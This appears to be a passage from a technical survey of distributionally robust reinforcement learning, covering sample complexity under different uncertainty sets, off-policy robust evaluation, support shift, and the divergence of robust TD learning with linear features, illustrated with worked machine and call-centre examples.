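At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1 the limit is 9.2, compared with 100 in the standard problem. A machine that never fails under the nominal kernel reaches the limit exactly, because its worst-case survival probability is 1 − δ. Shi and colleagues prove a slightly looser version, 1/(γ max{1 − γ, δ}), and call it the key difference between TV sets and the standard problem.

The argument also covers contamination sets, where the adversary makes this jump. For a Wasserstein ball, jumping to a distant state uses more of the radius. If no two states are more than d apart, the adversary can still send a share δ/d of the probability to the worst state, so the same limit holds with δ/d in place of δ.

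Chi-square and KL balls don't limit the span this way, because the adversary can't put probability on a state that is impossible under the nominal kernel. If the nominal kernel is deterministic, these balls contain only that kernel, and the span can be as large as in the standard problem.

To see how the span affects the number of samples, call it D. A simple bound allows an error proportional to D at every step and adds these errors up over 1/(1 − γ) steps, which gives D²/((1 − γ)²ε²) samples per state. This is too pessimistic. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so a difference in value of D takes roughly D steps to build up, and a process can't keep losing that much at every step. If it loses D about once every D steps, the variance of the next state's value averages about D²/D = D per step. The number of samples is then about

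D / ((1 − γ)² ε²)

Shi and colleagues make this rigorous by bounding the accumulated standard deviations. Setting D = 1/(1 − γ) in their bound gives the standard rate, and using the total variation (TV) limit on D gives the TV rate.

### Why chi-square and KL sets make rare outcomes matter

Let g(p) be the lowest survival probability in the ball around a machine that survives with probability p. The learner estimates p from n samples with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The delta method approximates g near p by a straight line, so the standard error of the estimate of g(p) is approximately the slope g′(p) times the standard error of the estimate of p.

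For a TV ball, g(p) = p − δ and the slope is 1, so taking the worst case shifts the estimate without magnifying its error. For a chi-square ball, g(p) = p − √(δp(1 − p)). If the failure probability f = 1 − p is small, the slope is roughly √δ/(2√f), which grows without limit as failures become rarer. But the error in the estimate of p shrinks in proportion to √f, which cancels this growth, so the error in the worst-case survival probability levels off at about √δ/(2√n), however rare failures are.

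A KL ball magnifies errors even more. The next table gives the standard error of g(p), multiplied by √n, for δ = 0.1.

| Failure probability | Standard or TV | Chi-square | KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.16 | 1.27 |

When the failure probability is one in a million, the worst machine in the KL ball fails at about 1.2% of steps. The adversary multiplies the failure probability by about 12,000 and the estimation error by about 1,300. A failure this rare hardly affects the standard value, so only the KL problem requires an accurate estimate of the original failure probability. Most samples contain no information about that probability, which is why p_min appears in the KL bounds.

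### The machine's sample size

The machine's robust value is 1/(1 − γg(p)). Applying the delta method again gives the number of observed steps in the up state needed for a standard error of ε:

n ≈ γ² g′(p)² p(1 − p) / (ε² (1 − γg(p))⁴)

For standard evaluation, g(p) = p and g′(p) = 1. With γ = 0.9, reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes about 5,600 steps at p = 0.9 and about 5,700 at p = 0.99. The table shows how many steps it takes to estimate each robust value with δ = 0.1, as a multiple of the steps for standard evaluation. It compares them at equal absolute error and at equal relative error (error as a fraction of the value).

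| Uncertainty set | Absolute, p = 0.9 | Absolute, p = 0.99 | Relative, p = 0.9 | Relative, p = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contamination | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| TV (and Wasserstein) | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| KL | 0.26 | 1.7 | 0.78 | 4.3 |
| Chi-square | 0.46 | 2.6 | 0.96 | 4.1 |

Making the machine less reliable shortens its expected life, so an error in the survival probability affects fewer future steps. This reduces the required sample size for every set. Under chi-square and KL, however, the slope g′(p) in the formula increases it. For chi-square, the slope is about 1.4 at p = 0.9, which is too small to offset the effect of the shorter life. At p = 0.99 it is about 2.6, which multiplies the sample size by 6.5 and more than offsets that effect.

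These figures apply to samples large enough to contain many failures. At p = 0.99, a sample of 100 steps has a 37% chance of containing no failures. In that case, chi-square and KL balls exclude the possibility of failure, and the straight-line approximation doesn't capture this error.

Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches the formula for n up to constants and logarithms. Their proof uses a problem with two states and one action, so the only difficulty is estimating a value, and the bound therefore applies to policy evaluation.

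To turn the formula into a rate, Yang and colleagues set the failure probability to (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.01 at γ = 0.99. For chi-square sets, this gave a lower bound that falls as δ grows, and they concluded that robust problems can need fewer samples than standard ones when the set is large. That conclusion is right for TV sets. For chi-square sets, they had chosen a machine that fails too often. Its failures give the adversary so much room that the worst machine has a short life. With a failure probability of about (1 − γ)²/δ, the worst machine still survives for roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, while the slope is much larger. When δ is well above 1 − γ, their formula then gives

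S δ / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

for evaluation. This exceeds the standard rate by a factor of δ/(1 − γ).

The contraction argument in the previous section gives an upper bound for evaluation. For chi-square sets, the sampling error in the worst-case expectation of the true value function is at most about √((1 + δ)/n) times the span, and the span is at most 1/(1 − γ). Dividing this error by 1 − γ, setting the result equal to ε and solving for n gives a total of S(1 + δ)/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples. For δ of 1 or more, the two bounds agree up to constants and logarithms, so evaluating a fixed policy under a chi-square set has the same rate as learning one, but without the factor A.

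### A problem that is hard for one set can be easy for another

For TV uncertainty sets, the original machine is a poor example of a hard problem because the adversary makes it fail within about ten steps, after which nothing more can happen to it. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, the lower bound that Yang and colleagues derive from this machine is about (1 − γ)³/δ³ = 1/1,000 of the correct policy-learning rate.

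A repairable machine remains hard to evaluate. Suppose that under the nominal kernel the machine never fails, and if it is down, it is repaired with probability 0.2 at each step. The TV adversary makes it fail with probability 0.1 and reduces the repair probability to 0.1. The machine then alternates between up and down indefinitely, so the learner's error in the repair probability affects the value each time the machine goes down.

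The following table compares three machines at γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1. Dividing each entry by ε² gives the number of samples per state needed for a standard error of ε at the worse of the two states.

| Machine | Standard | TV | Chi-square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fails with probability 0.01, no repair | 62,000 | 49 | 9,300 |
| Fails with probability 0.0001, no repair | 9,400 | 0.7 | 900,000 |
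| Never fails, repair probability 0.2 | 84 | 10,000 | 1,900 |

The largest sample sizes in the table are 62,000 for standard evaluation, 10,000 for TV and 900,000 for chi-square, each in a different row. They rank the three problems in the same order as the minimax rates, with TV needing the fewest samples and chi-square the most. Only the second row gives this ranking by itself. In the first row, both robust values need fewer samples than the standard value. In the third, both need more, and the TV value needs about 120 times as many as the standard one.

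A minimax comparison can mislead someone with one particular problem, as the third machine shows. The standard value of the up state is 100, and the learner gets it exactly right from any amount of data because no observed machine fails. The robust value, about 52, depends on what happens after a failure. An analyst who learns that TV sets are easier might collect only enough data for the standard value and find that the robust value is still very uncertain. In simulations on random problems, Yang and colleagues found that confidence intervals for the best policy's robust value seemed to get longer as the radius grew.

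The repairable machine also suggests that the TV rate for policy learning is the right one for evaluation. If the nominal repair probability is 2δ, with δ small but well above 1 − γ, the delta method gives about 1/(8δ(1 − γ)²ε²) samples per state, which matches the published TV rate apart from the constant. This calculation is weaker than a minimax theorem because it covers only the plug-in estimate in large samples. However, the plug-in estimate is also the maximum-likelihood estimate here, and other methods can't generally improve on it in large samples.

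### Is equal absolute error a fair comparison?

The published rates use the same absolute error ε for standard and robust values, although robust values are never larger and often much smaller. For the machine, an error of 0.5 is about 10% of the standard value of 5.26 but 14% of the TV value of 3.57. Robust evaluation could therefore appear to need fewer samples partly because it estimates a smaller number.

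For the machine under TV, measuring relative instead of absolute error removes about half of the saving in samples on a logarithmic scale. The absolute error is proportional to the square of the value, so the relative error is proportional to the value itself. At p = 0.9, the robust value needs 0.21 times the standard sample size for equal absolute error and 0.46 times for equal relative error, so it remains easier to learn on both measures. Under chi-square at p = 0.9, the ratio rises from 0.46 for absolute error to 0.96 for relative error, and the saving almost disappears.

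Relative error has its own problem, because adding a constant to every reward changes it. If the machine's reward were 1 higher per step in both states, each value would rise by 10 at γ = 0.9. The learner's absolute error would stay the same, but the relative error would shrink, by a larger factor for the robust value than for the standard one. Adding a constant doesn't change the TV limit on the span either, so the reduction in the minimax rate isn't just a result of smaller values. A robust value can be close to 1/(1 − γ) at every state and still have a span below the limit.

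When a value is used to make a decision, the estimate must be more accurate the closer the value is to the point where the decision changes. Suppose installing the machine costs 4, p = 0.9 and γ = 0.9. The standard value is 1.26 above the cost, and it takes about 140 observed steps for that gap to equal two standard errors. The TV value is only 0.43 below the cost, so the same test takes about 260 steps, even though the TV estimate is less noisy. With a chi-square set, the value is 0.37 below the cost and the test takes about 750 steps.

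## What changes when the data are logged or must be gathered by acting?

The sample sizes in the previous section assume a simulator that the learner can set to any state. Hospital records, or a robot's own experience, contain only the states that occurred. For example, the repairable machine from the previous section, with γ = 0.99 and a TV radius of 0.1, never fails under the nominal kernel, so records that begin with a working machine contain no repairs, however long they are. Its robust value still depends on the nominal repair probability. With no data on repairs, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1, and the robust value anything from 9.2 to 90.1.

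### Coverage under the worst-case kernel

Coverage means that the data include the states and actions that matter for the estimate. In standard evaluation, these are the ones the policy reaches in the nominal environment, while robust evaluation also requires the ones it would reach under the worst-case kernel.

Suppose the estimate of W(V) has a small error at each state-action pair. To first order, the error in the robust value is the discounted sum of these errors, each weighted by how often the policy visits the pair under the worst-case kernel. A pair that is rare in the data but common under that kernel therefore contributes a large error. The learner also needs some data about states the adversary could have chosen but didn't, to confirm that they are no worse, but this data can be less precise.

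The simplest way to guarantee coverage is to require data on every state-action pair. Shi and colleagues show that their bounds for a simulator also hold for independent logged transitions if SA is replaced by 1/μ_min, where μ_min is now the probability of the rarest state-action pair in the data. If all pairs are equally common, 1/μ_min equals SA and the bounds stay the same. With 20 pairs, one of which makes up a millionth of the data, the factor rises from 20 to a million. This can be far too pessimistic for evaluating one policy, since the policy may never reach the rare pair under any kernel in the set.

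### Sets defined by bounded density ratios

*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* develops a method for logged data that needs coverage only where the worst-case kernel takes the policy. Its uncertainty set limits how much the adversary can multiply or divide each transition probability:

1/Λ ≤ q(s′) / P₀(s′) ≤ Λ

The analyst chooses Λ, which can vary with the state and action. At Λ = 1, the set contains only the nominal kernel. For any finite Λ, the adversary cannot create a transition that is impossible under P₀. The same set can represent hidden confounding, where an unrecorded variable affected both the logged action and the next state, if that variable is drawn afresh at each step.

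To do the most damage, the adversary multiplies the probabilities of the worst outcomes by Λ and divides the rest by Λ. The probabilities must still sum to one, so the worst outcomes must have a total nominal probability of τ = 1/(1 + Λ). The worst-case expectation is then

W(V) = (1/Λ) E₀[V] + (1 − 1/Λ) T(V)

where T(V) is the tail mean, the average of V over the worst share τ of outcomes. (In finance it is called conditional value at risk.)

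For the original machine, with a survival probability of 0.9 and no repairs, the worst third of outcomes when Λ = 2 consists of all the failures, with probability 0.1, and enough survivals to make up the rest. If v is the value of being up, the tail mean is 0.7v, so W(V) is half of 0.9v plus half of 0.7v, or 0.8v. The adversary therefore doubles the failure probability to 0.2, and at γ = 0.9 the robust value is again 3.57.

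As with the learned thresholds discussed earlier, one observed next state gives an unbiased estimate of W(V) if the learner knows the right threshold β. Here β is the value that separates the worst share τ of outcomes from the others, and the estimate is

Y(s′) = V(s′)/Λ + (1 − 1/Λ) [ β + (1 + Λ) min(V(s′) − β, 0) ]

For the machine, β is v. The estimate is v after a survival and −v after a failure, with an average of 0.8v. The method repeatedly estimates β by quantile regression on one part of the data, then fits the robust action values Q(s, a) to the targets r + γY(s′) on another part. The correct β maximises the average of Y, so when the next-state values are smoothly distributed, a small error in β has only a second-order effect on that average.

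### Weighting the data by worst-case visits

Errors in this fitted Q carry over to the robust value estimate, so if a flexible model such as a neural network learns Q slowly, the estimate converges slowly too. The paper corrects for this with a second component, the robust visitation ratio w(s, a). This is the discounted share of time the policy spends at the state-action pair (s, a) under the worst-case kernel, divided by that pair's share of the data.

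Even data from the policy being evaluated need this reweighting, because a machine that starts in the up state spends 53% of its discounted time there under the nominal kernel but only 36% under the worst-case kernel.

To estimate w, the learner first reweights the observed transitions, by Λ if the next state's value is below the threshold and by 1/Λ otherwise. It then looks for a w that makes the worst-case flows balance, meaning that the discounted share of time in each state equals the share that starts there plus the share that arrives from other states. With many states, the learner can't check every balance separately, so it chooses w to minimize the largest imbalance over a rich class of test functions.

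Bounding the one-step ratios doesn't guarantee that w is bounded. With Λ = 2, the adversary can double the probability of the same kind of rare event at every step, so after 20 steps a state could be about a million times as likely. The theory therefore separately assumes that w is bounded.

### How the first-order error cancels

The final estimate starts from the fitted value at the initial state s₀ and adds a correction:

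V̂(s₀) + 1/(1 − γ) × average of ŵ(s, a) [ r + γY(s′) − Q̂(s, a) ]

The term in square brackets is the difference between a target and the current estimate, as in TD learning. Suppose the fitted value of the machine is 3.87, which is 0.30 too high. The average target in the up state is 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 3.87, or about 3.79, so the average difference is −0.084. Under the worst-case kernel, the machine is up for an expected 3.57 discounted steps. The correction is the product of these two numbers, −0.30, which removes the error.

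Suppose the learner overestimates the visits by 10%. The correction becomes −0.33, and the final error is −0.03, a tenth the size of the original error. If the fitted values are exactly right, the average difference is zero and errors in w have no effect. The remaining error therefore depends on the product of the errors in Q and w, plus the squares of the largest errors in Q and β. If the errors in Q, w and β all shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of logged transitions, their combined contribution is smaller than the ordinary sampling error of order 1/√n. To keep these fitting errors separate from the sampling error, the paper fits the components on one part of the data and averages the correction over another.

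An estimator like this is called orthogonal because it is insensitive to small errors in its components. At Λ = 1, it reduces to a known estimator for standard off-policy evaluation.

In the paper's title, "sharp" means that the bound is the tightest possible given the distribution of the data and the chosen Λ, so the target is the worst-case value itself rather than something below it. Some earlier methods for confounded data limited the logging policy's action probabilities instead of the transition kernel, and gave looser bounds when there were more than two actions. "Efficient" means that the estimator has the smallest possible variance in large samples among a broad class of well-behaved estimators, and this does not require a parametric model of the data. The estimate is also approximately normal, so subtracting 1.64 standard errors gives a 95% lower confidence bound on the worst-case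 value.

The paper proves that the estimate is still a lower bound on the true worst-case value in two cases where some components are wrong even with unlimited data. If Q is correct, errors in β can only lower the average target, so the estimate is at or below the true value for any nonnegative w. If β is wrong but Q exactly solves the Bellman equation for that β, Q itself gives a lower bound and the correction averages zero. Neither case covers arbitrary errors in Q combined with errors in w, which can make the estimate too high or too low.

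### What the experiments found

The main experiment uses a control problem with one continuous state variable and two actions. Each of the ten repetitions uses 20,000 logged transitions. Values are on a scale from 0 to 1. The root-mean-square errors below are calculated from the reported mean squared errors.

| Λ | Q only | w only | Orthogonal estimator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.052 | 0.002 |
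| 2 | 0.064 | 0.060 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 0.099 | 0.118 | 0.093 |
| 8 | 0.079 | 0.229 | 0.076 |

The orthogonal estimator has the lowest error in every row. Its advantage is large at Λ = 1, but from Λ = 2 onwards its lead over the Q estimator is well within the reported spread between repetitions. With the same policy and amount of data, its error is about 25 times as large for the robust value in the second row as for the standard value in the first.

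Some of this error probably comes from fitting the components rather than from a shortage of data. The estimates tended to be too low when the optimisation went badly, so the researchers fitted the components five times in each repetition and took the 80th percentile of the estimates. This is a reasonable fix in a simulation, but it makes the experiment a weaker test of the theory.

A second experiment evaluates a treatment policy for sepsis in a simulator built from hospital records. At Λ = 1, the orthogonal estimator's median was 0.532, which agrees with the value from direct simulation, while the Q estimator gave 0.546. At Λ = 4, where the true worst-case value is unknown, the orthogonal estimate fell to 0.338.

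### Sampling error and environment shift in one set

Wang, Gao and Zha (2020), in *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, use logged data to bound the value of a target policy. At each state, they put a Wasserstein ball around the observed distribution of actions and next states, then compute the policy's lowest and highest values over the resulting set. If the environment stays the same, they choose the radius to cover sampling error, so the two values form a confidence interval for the standard value. If the environment may change, the two values bound the policy's value under an adversarial shift.

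The orthogonal estimator instead fixes Λ in advance and accounts for sampling error afterwards with a standard error. This separates the two sources of uncertainty, but relies on large samples and accurate estimates of several components. Wang and colleagues also give finite-sample guarantees that require only trajectories generated by the logging policy and the nominal kernel, not independent transitions.

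A Wasserstein ball can include next states that never followed a given state in the records, but the analyst still needs to know what happens after those states. Wang and colleagues assume that the logging policy visits every state and takes every action with positive probability. The records of the machine that never fails don't meet this condition, and changing the radius wouldn't supply the missing repair data.

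### When no behaviour reaches the necessary states

A learner that gathers its own data can try to improve coverage by exploring. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows that improving coverage this way can be impossible, because the worst-case kernel may lead to states that the nominal kernel never reaches. The paper calls this support shift.

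Their example is essentially the repairable machine with two repair methods. A working machine gives a reward of 1 per step, and a broken one gives 0. In training, a working machine never fails. One repair method succeeds with probability p and the other with a lower probability q, but the learner isn't told which is which. Each episode has three steps and starts with a working machine.

Under a TV set of radius δ, with δ at most q, in the worst case the machine breaks with probability δ after the first step. The learner then has one chance to repair it before the last step, and choosing the wrong repair method lowers the robust value by δ(p − q). The learner never sees a broken machine in training, so it can only guess which method is better. If each method is equally likely to be the better one, the average loss per episode is δ(p − q)/2, no matter how many episodes came before.

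The usual measure here is regret, the total shortfall in robust value over K episodes. An algorithm that learns has regret that grows more slowly than K, but in this example every algorithm's regret grows in proportion to K. Chaining copies of the example gives a lower bound of order δHK for episodes of length H. A simulator removes the difficulty because the learner can start it with the machine already broken. Logged data with good coverage also remove it. For TV sets, Lu and colleagues list a bound by Blanchet and coauthors of order CH⁴S²A/ε², where C measures how well the data cover the states that matter for robustness.

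Even if every state is reachable in training, some may be reached too rarely for efficient learning. If the machine fails in training with probability 2^(−H), the learner needs a number of episodes exponential in H to observe repairs.

### An assumption that makes the missing states irrelevant

Lu and colleagues restore learnability for TV sets by assuming that the lowest optimal robust value is zero. The adversary still moves probability δ to the worst state, possibly one that never occurs in training, but the learner already knows that this state's value is zero. The remaining probability stays on next states that can occur under the nominal kernel. W(V) is then 1 − δ times the lowest expected value of V over distributions that multiply no nominal probability by more than 1/(1 − δ).

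The original machine satisfies the assumption because it stays down for good after a failure and earns no reward. A robot that can fall over and end the task is similar. Lu and colleagues' inventory application satisfies the assumption with an absorbing emergency state that has no reward. A machine that can be repaired also satisfies it if the nominal repair probability is at most δ, because the adversary can then cancel all repairs, which gives a broken machine a value of zero.

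Under this assumption, the algorithm needs on the order of min{H, 1/δ}H²SA/ε² episodes to find a policy within ε of the best, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the TV rate for a simulator, with H in place of 1/(1 − γ).

With nonnegative rewards, wrongly assuming a zero minimum can only make the robust value too low. For the repairable machine with a repair probability of 0.2, that assumption would give 9.2 instead of 52. The value 9.2 is a valid lower bound, and the best one available without data on repairs.

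### Can other sets avoid the problem?

KL and chi-square adversaries cannot create new transitions, so a repairable machine that never fails in training never fails under these sets either, and the learner needs no data on repairs. But if the machine fails once in a million steps, a KL ball of radius 0.1 raises the failure probability to about 1.2%, as the previous section showed, and repairs then matter a great deal. Estimating the repair probability with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 1,600 steps with a broken machine. A simulator can provide these steps directly. A learner that must wait for failures needs about 320 of them, because each lasts five steps on average, and that takes about 320 million steps.

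He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, turn this into a general measure of difficulty. For each policy, step and state, they divide the probability of visiting that state under the worst-case kernel by the same probability under the nominal kernel, and call the largest ratio C. In the standard problem, C is 1. When C is finite, their algorithm's regret grows as √(CK) for TV, chi-square and KL sets, ignoring other factors. For KL, they also assume that positive transition probabilities have a lower limit. They prove a lower bound of the same order in C and K, and construct problems where C is exponential in the number of actions.

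This replaces the zero-value assumption with one about exploration and extends the results beyond TV sets. Neither condition is strictly weaker than the other. A machine that never fails in training and can't be repaired has an infinite C under a TV set, but its robust value is easy to learn because the down state is worth zero.

Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, claim to need neither assumption for chi-square and KL sets. They argue that rarely visited states cause no difficulty for these sets, and give sample complexities of order

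H⁵(1 + δ)SA/ε² for chi-square, and H⁵ exp(2H²)SA/(p_min ε²) for KL

where p_min is the smallest positive nominal transition probability under the optimal robust policy. The KL bound is already exponential in the horizon. At H = 10, the exponential factor alone is about 10⁸⁷, so it doesn't conflict with the hardness results.

The chi-square bound conflicts with them, and an example suggests that it can't hold in general. In the example, a device goes through up to 60 stages that pay nothing. At each stage, with probability 1/2 it settles permanently into a working state that pays 1 per step, and otherwise it moves on to the next stage. If it gets through the last stage without settling, it breaks down, and the learner must choose between two repair methods with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, without knowing which is which. A successful repair pays 1 at the final step.

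A chi-square ball of radius 1 around a fair coin contains a coin that always lands on the bad side, so the worst-case device always breaks down. The same ball reduces the repair probability to 0.6 with the better method and 0 with the other, and these are also the robust values. In training, however, a breakdown occurs about once in 10¹⁸ episodes, whatever the learner does. For ε = 0.1, the chi-square bound gives only about 10¹³ samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each extra stage doubles the number of episodes needed, while the bound grows only as a power of the horizon. Ghosh and colleagues would need another condition to exclude cases like this, such as the limit on C that He and colleagues use.

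These papers all concern learning a policy, but evaluating a fixed policy for the device is just as hard. If there is only one repair method, the learner has no choice to make. The robust value is still the worst-case probability that the repair succeeds, and the learner can't estimate that probability without seeing breakdowns.

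## What goes wrong when values must be approximated?

Most of the methods so far store a separate value for each state. A robot arm has too many combinations of joint angles and speeds for that, so the learner has to approximate the value function with a limited number of parameters. With the simplest kind of approximation, a linear one, ordinary TD learning converges, but robust TD learning can diverge even when every target is correct on average.

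Linear approximation gives each state a few numbers called features, φ₁(s), φ₂(s) and so on, and estimates its value as a weighted sum:

V_θ(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + …

A Bellman update usually turns a function of this form into one that no choice of weights θ can match. The learner therefore replaces the result with the closest function that does have this form, a step called projection and written Π. "Closest" means the smallest average squared error, where each state s counts with a weight d(s):

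‖x‖² = Σₛ d(s) x(s)²

The aim is then to solve the projected Bellman equation, V_θ = Π B(V_θ), where B is the standard or the robust operator. To find this solution, TD learning with features adds α [target − V_θ(s)] φ(s) to θ after each transition. The weight d(s) is then the share of steps that the trajectory spends in state s.

### Why ordinary TD converges

Suppose the data come from the policy under evaluation. Let x be the difference between two value functions. The standard Bellman operator averages x over next states and multiplies the result by γ. At each state, the square of an average is at most the average of the squares:

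(Σₛ′ P(s′ | s) x(s′))² ≤ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s) x(s′)²

We then average both sides over s with weights d(s). In the long run, the share of steps that arrive at s′ equals the share spent there, so Σₛ d(s) P(s′ | s) = d(s′), and the right-hand side becomes ‖x‖². The transition step therefore never makes an error larger. Projection doesn't either, because it is orthogonal. The whole update multiplies errors by at most γ, so the projected equation has exactly one solution. That solution's error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the error of the best linear fit.

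A call centre that is either quiet or busy illustrates the method. A quiet centre becomes busy with probability 0.001 per step, and a busy one becomes quiet with probability 0.2. It costs 1 per step to run when quiet and 2 when busy, and γ is 0.99. The learner's only feature is the current cost, so it estimates the total discounted cost as θ from the quiet state and 2θ from the busy state, although the true totals are about 100 and 105. Even so, each projected update changes θ to 1 + 0.989θ, so θ converges to about 91. This is reasonably close to the true total for the quiet state, where the centre spends 99.5% of its time, but the estimate for the busy state is about 182, which is far too high.

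### How the worst-case step breaks the proof

Suppose the call centre's transition probabilities can vary within a contamination set with δ = 0.1. The adversary makes the centre busy as often as it can, because the values are costs. The true robust costs are about 135 and 138. With the same feature, each projected update now changes θ to 1 + 1.086θ. Starting from zero, the estimate passes 45,000 after 100 updates, and no θ solves the projected equation.

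The problem arises because the updates weight each state by how often it occurs under the nominal chain, rather than under the worst-case kernel. Sampling bias plays no part, since contamination targets are unbiased. In the quiet state, the target is about 1 + 1.09θ, which is above the current estimate θ and raises it. In the busy state, the target is about 2 + 1.80θ, which is below the current estimate 2θ once θ exceeds about 10 and lowers it. But the nominal chain visits the busy state in only 0.5% of steps, too rarely to offset the increase from the quiet state. Under the worst-case kernel, the centre would be busy 36% of the time, and with those weights the multiplier would be 0.96 instead of 1.086.

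The proof fails at the step that used the long-run shares. The busy state has a weight of 0.005 in the nominal distribution, but a worst-case transition from that distribution leads to it with probability 0.104. Squared errors there can therefore count 21 times as much after the transition as before. The robust operator is still a contraction when error is measured by its largest value at any state, but projection may increase that value, so neither measure of error works for both the operator and the projection.

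Off-policy learning has the same difficulty in the standard problem. Wang and Zou call the robust version "off-transition-kernel" learning, where importance sampling is impossible because the kernel is unknown.

### A condition that restores convergence

Tamar, Mannor and Xu (2014), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs using Function Approximation*, give a condition under which the proof works again. Let P̂ be the kernel that generates the data. For some β below 1, every kernel P in the uncertainty set must satisfy

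γ P(s′ | s) ≤ β P̂(s′ | s)

for all states s and s′, with the policy's actions filled in. The difference between two robust updates at s is at most γ times the expected difference at the next state under some kernel in the set. The condition bounds this by β times the expected difference under P̂, and the chain that generates the data has the right weights for P̂. The projected robust operator is then a β-contraction, and the error of its solution is at most 1/(1 − β) times that of the best linear fit.

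In practice, this allows only small uncertainty sets. Suppose a machine fails with nominal probability 0.1 and can be repaired, so the learner must also approximate the value of a broken machine. With a TV ball and γ = 0.9, the largest failure probability in the set must stay below 0.1/0.9, which limits the radius to about 0.011. At γ = 0.99, the limit is about 0.001. The error bound also gets looser near the limit. With a radius of 0.01 and γ = 0.9, β is 0.99, so the factor 1/(1 − β) is 100, compared with 10 for standard evaluation.

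Tamar and colleagues exempt transitions to terminal states, whose value the learner already knows. The exemption covers the original machine's breakdown, which is permanent, so only the machine's survival probability counts, and the radius can be anything below 0.1.

A planner who knows the uncertainty set can also choose P̂, which a learner with only nominal data cannot do. The method computes the worst-case expectation from the known set and uses the simulated trajectory only to determine which states to weight. For the repairable machine, simulating failures with probability (0.1 + δ)/(1 + 2δ) instead of 0.1 raises the limit on the radius to about 0.056.

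Rare transitions make the condition much harder to meet. A TV ball of any positive radius violates it if some transition between nonterminal states has nominal probability zero. A chi-square ball can multiply a probability p by 1 + √(δ(1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p shrinks. Li et al. (2026), in a paper on continuous state spaces, credit Zhou et al. (2023) with showing that sets based on such divergences can violate the condition whatever the discount factor.

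Roy and colleagues combine projection with their proxy region and need a stricter condition, α² + γ²β² < 1/2. Here α is the constant that Tamar and colleagues call β, and β is the error of the proxy region. Without terminal states, α cannot be below γ, because the probabilities on each side of the 2014 condition sum to one. So even if the proxy region is exact, γ must be below about 0.71, which gives an effective horizon of less than four steps.

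The 2014 condition is sufficient for convergence but much stricter than necessary. For the call centre, it would limit the contamination radius to about 0.00001, but the updates only start to diverge at about 0.011. Still, learning can diverge even if the condition fails at only one state. *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning* (Tamar, Xu and Mannor, 2013) gives an example where this happens even though the learner does not approximate that state's value.

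### The option-trading experiment

Tamar and colleagues tested their method on American-style options, which the owner may exercise at any time before they expire. In the simulation, the price goes up or down by a fixed factor at each step. Each experiment estimated the probability of an upward move from simulated price histories and used its 95% confidence interval as the uncertainty set. The features were smooth bumps spread over price and time. With γ = 0.98, the condition allows a probability of 0.5 to rise to only about 0.51. The researchers deliberately chose a set large enough to violate the condition severely, but had no convergence problems.

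This is encouraging, but option trading is an easy test because time is part of the state and every option expires, so an error cannot circulate indefinitely between the same states the way it does in the call centre. The experiment also concerned control, since the algorithm alternated between evaluating an exercise rule and improving it. Over 100 runs, the robust rule gave both low and high payoffs less often than the ordinary one. When the true probability of an upward move depended on the price, which neither model allowed for, the robust rule did better throughout.

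Their theory for this alternation assumes that the largest evaluation error at any state and action stays below some η. The policy then eventually stays within 2γη/(1 − γ)² of optimal, which is 4,900η at γ = 0.98. The evaluation theorem bounds only a weighted average of the error, so it doesn't provide such an η.

### Features that cannot diverge

Some approximations need no condition, such as the non-overlapping tiles, kernel smoothing and nearest-neighbour averages that Tamar and colleagues list. Each projects by replacing the value at a state with an average of values at other states, and averaging can't increase the largest error. The robust operator multiplies that error by at most γ, so the combined update is a γ-contraction.

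But tiles can remove the robustness from the estimate. If one tile covers both states of the call centre, the learner gives them the same value, so the adversary gains nothing by making the centre busy. The estimate converges to 100.5, close to the standard cost of the quiet state and well below the robust costs of 135 and 138. Tiles must be fine enough to separate the states between which the adversary moves probability.

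*RAAM* (Petrik and Subramanian, 2014) instead uses robustness to counter approximation error, even when the environment is not uncertain. Grouping states hides differences between them. Treating the problem as a robust MDP makes the resulting policy less sensitive to the error this causes, and reduces the bound on the policy's loss by a factor of 1/(1 − γ).

### Minimising the error instead of iterating

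A learner could avoid repeated projection by choosing θ to minimise the square of the Bellman residual, V_θ − B(V_θ). In the standard problem, the residual is linear in θ, so its square is convex and any local minimum is global.

With rewards, the robust residual is V_θ − r − γW(V_θ). Because W is concave in the values, the residual is a convex function of θ, but the square of a convex function need not be convex. If the residual is negative in the middle and positive on both sides, its square has two minima with a local maximum between them.

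The call centre has this shape if the costs of 1 and 2 are revenues instead. The adversary now keeps the centre quiet, and the true robust values are about 100 and 104. With the same single feature and the nominal weights, the average squared residual has one local minimum at θ = 23 and another at θ = −10.6. The residual is much lower at the second, 0.09 compared with 0.74, even though the estimated values there are negative and the revenues are always positive. Negative estimates make the busy state look worse than the quiet one, so the calculation uses the wrong worst case.

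The projected equation also has two solutions here, at about 84 and −11.6. One sign change in the rewards thus takes the equation from no solution to two. An algorithm that minimises the projected error can find θ = −11.6, where that error is exactly zero.

Wang and Zou's gradient method minimises such an objective for contamination sets. The minimum over states has kinks, so they replace it with a smooth approximation based on the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. For a smoothing parameter ϱ and S states, this changes the exact robust values by at most

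γδ log S / ((1 − γ)ϱ)

For the call centre, ϱ = 10 gives a bound of about 0.7. The gradient contains a product of two expectations, and estimating it would ordinarily require two independent next states from the same state. The algorithm avoids this with a second set of weights that tracks one of the expectations on a faster time scale. The standard method of this kind is called TDC, for TD with gradient correction.

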